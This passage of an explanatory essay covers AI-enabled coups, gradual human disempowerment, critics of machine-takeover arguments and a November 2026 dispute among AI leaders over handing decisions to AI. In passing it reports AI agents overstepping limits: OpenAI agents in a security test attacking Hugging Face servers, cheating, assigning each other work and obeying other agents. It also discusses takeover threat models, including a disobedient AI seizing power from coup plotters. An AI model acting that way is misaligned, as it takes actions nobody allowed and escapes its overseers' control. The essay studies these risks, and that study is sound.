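In a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a successful coup of this kind would be evidence that AI alignment was working, because the AI would have taken over a country and then handed it to the person who asked. The commenter also argues that plotters would make it much easier for a disobedient AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust it with the takeover and would have few people available to keep it in check.

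The argument is also weaker if opponents of a coup might have similar AI. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that a lead in published models doesn't last long. But a coup might take only days, and defenders who had downloaded a good model would still need the computers to run it. The danger therefore depends on how far ahead the plotters are when they act, which outsiders may not know if the best model is still secret.

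### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or an AI rebellion. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to do the work. This need for human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

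In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. A person can reliably buy a coffee because other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and the buyer earns money from other useful work. If AI does most of the work, wages will no longer give people this purchasing power. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may also lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI decide.

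People could become richer while losing economic influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy grows tenfold while consumers' share of spending falls from 70 to 14 per cent. Consumers would buy twice as much as before, but businesses would have less reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy.

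Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This has limited harmful ideas, because a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might eventually spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm and was spread mostly by people, so it is only weak evidence that ideas could spread without them.

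Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. The comparison with oil also leaves out policing. Even the richest oil states have needed human police, whereas AI might let a government predict and prevent protests with far fewer officers.

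Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as the main actor and leaves out conflict. As he reads it, every feedback makes the decline worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise for and against AI according to what they think it will do, possibly long before it can do it. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

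The historical cases partly support Jedlička. GE's machinists went on strike over the new lathes, and American families sued Meta over its designs. But he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to correct the decline and argue that these could backfire. The strike at Lynn worked because GE needed operators, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of bargaining power. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth decline than they describe, but he does not show that the opposition would win.

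Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can reverse the delegation. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights for thirty years still controls them if its council can order a change and somebody knows how to make it.

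Such alternatives may not last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to train them. The council might keep its legal right to switch the system off but have no traffic engineers left to do the work.

### When obedient AI makes narrow rule more likely

The danger of a coup is linked to the danger of disobedient AI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that advanced AI obeys the people who control it and, if it does, a 0.3 chance that those people are a small group ruling over everyone else. The probability of narrow rule is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, that of shared control is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that of disobedient AI is the remaining 0.20.

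The second column shows what happens if better safety research raises the chance of obedience to 0.95 and nothing else changes. The last two show what happens if the chance of a small group being in control also rises or falls.

| Outcome | Obedience 0.80, small group 0.30 | Obedience 0.95, small group 0.30 | Obedience 0.95, small group 0.40 | Obedience 0.95, small group 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
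| Narrow rule | 0.24 | 0.285 | 0.38 | 0.095 |
| Shared control | 0.56 | 0.665 | 0.57 | 0.855 |
| Disobedient AI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Raising obedience alone makes narrow rule more likely, because some of the AI that would have disobeyed now obeys a small group. It still lowers the chance of either narrow rule or disobedient AI from 0.44 to 0.335. If narrow rule does harm *N* and disobedient AI does harm *D*, more obedience reduces the expected harm as long as 0.3 × *N* is less than *D*. Less obedience is better only if narrow rule is more than about 3.3 times as bad as disobedient AI.

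The case for making AI obedient is weaker if obedience also makes power easier to seize. A would-be ruler who can rely on his AI has more reason to attempt a coup and less need for soldiers who might refuse. If the chance of narrow rule given obedient AI rises to 0.4, the combined chance of the two bad outcomes is 0.43, almost the same as before the safety research. If limits on power reduce that conditional chance to 0.1, the combined chance is 0.145.

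The LessWrong comment's point about trust complicates the calculation further. If plotters give their AI more power and check it less, the AI is less likely to obey when a small group is trying to rule. The calculation uses a single figure for obedience, so it does not account for this difference. It also counts an AI that refuses to help with a coup as disobedient, although this refusal protects people. And shared control may not last, because gradual disempowerment could begin from it.

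### How everyone can lose control at once

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Several parties can all become unable to achieve their goals at the same time, and the disruption from AI may be enough to cause this.

One example is two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices automatically. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the case in 2011 and worked out the rules. One seller's software priced a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. The price eventually passed $23 million, which a book starting at $100 would do after 52 rounds at that rate.

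Neither seller could sell the book, Amazon earned no commission, and customers had to look elsewhere. The software had no goal of its own and gained nothing. Each program followed its owner's rule correctly, but neither owner had considered what the other's rule would do.

The Hugging Face attack had a similar result, though the software was much more capable. OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, but the agents did not improve their test scores.

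The reverse is also possible. Traffic lights stop drivers from crossing whenever they like, but they help most drivers reach their destinations more reliably. Similarly, a rule that restricts AI companies might leave both the companies and the public better able to get what they want. This matters for the dispute between steering and fallibility, because evidence that an elite has lost some control over AI does little to show that the public, or anyone else, has gained it.

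### The case against machine takeover

Some critics think the idea of machines taking control is confused. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argued this, writing for the Internet Governance Project, in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had compared AI to a meteorite heading towards Earth. Tegmark asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Mueller answered that people decide which tasks AI performs.

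He distinguishes three kinds of control. A person or machine adjusts its behaviour to serve a purpose, as a guided missile homes in on the target its user chose. Markets, laws and other institutions coordinate many people without anyone directing the process. Governments then use public policy to try to correct the results. In his view, computers extend the first two kinds but never acquire purposes of their own, because only living things have values. A machine could rival people only if it could survive and reproduce without them, and he thinks engineers are no closer to this than they were in 1950.

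Mueller accepts that AI can be dangerous. He discusses AI-powered drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 and, according to a UN report, needed no data connection to their operators. But people built those weapons and chose what they should attack, so he holds those people responsible. He thinks talk of machines escaping control distracts from the people behind them.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) instead compares language models with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses an enormous body of human writing. Both summaries are useful but incomplete. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and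 on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

They think people mistake these models for intelligent agents because chatbots talk like characters in a story. They accept that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but say more data and computing power will not turn a large model into one. They worry more about who owns the models, because concentrated ownership could let a few companies take most of the benefits.

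AI agents are a good test of both views because their owners let them choose the steps as well as do the work. Mueller's claim about tasks is true of OpenAI's first instruction to its agents, to solve the problems in a security test, but not of much that followed. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to give one another assignments.

Mueller would probably reply that people designed the test, rewarded cheating and left a way to reach the internet. This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it doesn't support his claim that AI can act only on what people tell it to value. Like the coin-collecting agent, a model may learn to pursue something its developers never intended. This matters even if the model has no feelings or values. Chin and colleagues count an AI agent as able to set goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious.

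Mueller also points to the off switch, but OpenAI's didn't help while nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. His claim that no AI system can yet sustain itself without people is stronger. Software can copy itself without being alive, as WannaCry did, but it still needs computers and electricity that people supply. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on whether AI can replicate without help is speculative.

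Farrell and colleagues' description of large models also looks incomplete given the agents of 2026. A large model connected to tools and trained to finish long tasks can plan, act and adjust to what it finds, even if it learned this from human writing. Their comparison of models with institutions is still useful. The agents on OpenAI's message board shared information and divided up work much as an organisation does, and some went ahead because another agent told them to.

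Neither view gives much reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks reduced the economy to a few key figures before the 2008 financial crisis and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Relying on a bank's model can go wrong even if the model is not an agent. Mueller relies on public policy to correct what markets and institutions do, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of correction to weaken as governments come to need their citizens less.

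### The "handover" dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI voluntarily. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, attributed a consensus on this to "some employees" without saying how many. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

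Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, attributes it to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In Lovely's wording, the phrase appears in brackets in a question about what Anthropic's vision of a better world should be in 5, 10 or 15 years. The slide shows that someone at Anthropic raised the idea, but it is poor evidence that the company adopted it.

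Other executives stated their views openly. Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them welcomed it. In reports of private conversations, it's easy to confuse expecting people to lose control with wanting them to give it up.

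Amodei denied the same day wanting people to surrender their free will to AI. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, he said people have long defended autocracy by claiming it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He wrote that people should not give up self-government for efficiency even if that were true, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supports much of this automation, but he wants limits on AI that builds its own successors and thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses that threaten jobs. He also accepts that people may prefer to do some things themselves even when AI does them better. He said his rivals sold much the same products and accused them of "vibes-based" positioning.

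His earlier statements mostly fit this distinction. According to Mills, he said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less easily. In it he describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered this economy as one possibility and said that human values might guide it.

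All the companies had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and on 25 November the shares fell below their price on the first day of trading (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Its rivals could gain from making it look hostile to human control. Amodei's point about products is therefore useful, because what a company lets its agents do is better evidence of its position than a slogan. By this standard, OpenAI and Meta have also delegated a great deal to AI, and both have had agents exceed their permissions.

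Lovely thinks the executives' quarrel misses the main problem. "No one voted for this," he writes, arguing that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour at all. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but they didn't ask whether Claude should exist, and Anthropic could decide what to do with the answers. In a September interview, Amodei said he was open to some form of joint oversight by democratic governments but expected it to take years. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

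Lovely's objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are building similar systems. Lovely's claim that the public would vote against the project is only a prediction, and nobody voted on the printing press or the car either. But the inventors of those technologies did not think they might be endangering everyone, whereas Amodei has warned of that danger while building AI. Elected governments could still stop the project or put it to a vote, but if they don't, the companies' decision to go ahead will stand.

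Lovely accepts part of the case for delegation. If robot surgeons became much safer than human ones, he writes, letting humans operate might become unethical. He objects when a small group of technologists makes such a choice permanently for everyone, instead of letting individuals hand over particular decisions. This distinction is reasonable, but individual choices can add up to a permanent one. If nearly all patients choose the robot for their own operations, hospitals will stop training surgeons, and a later patient who wants a human surgeon may not be able to find one.
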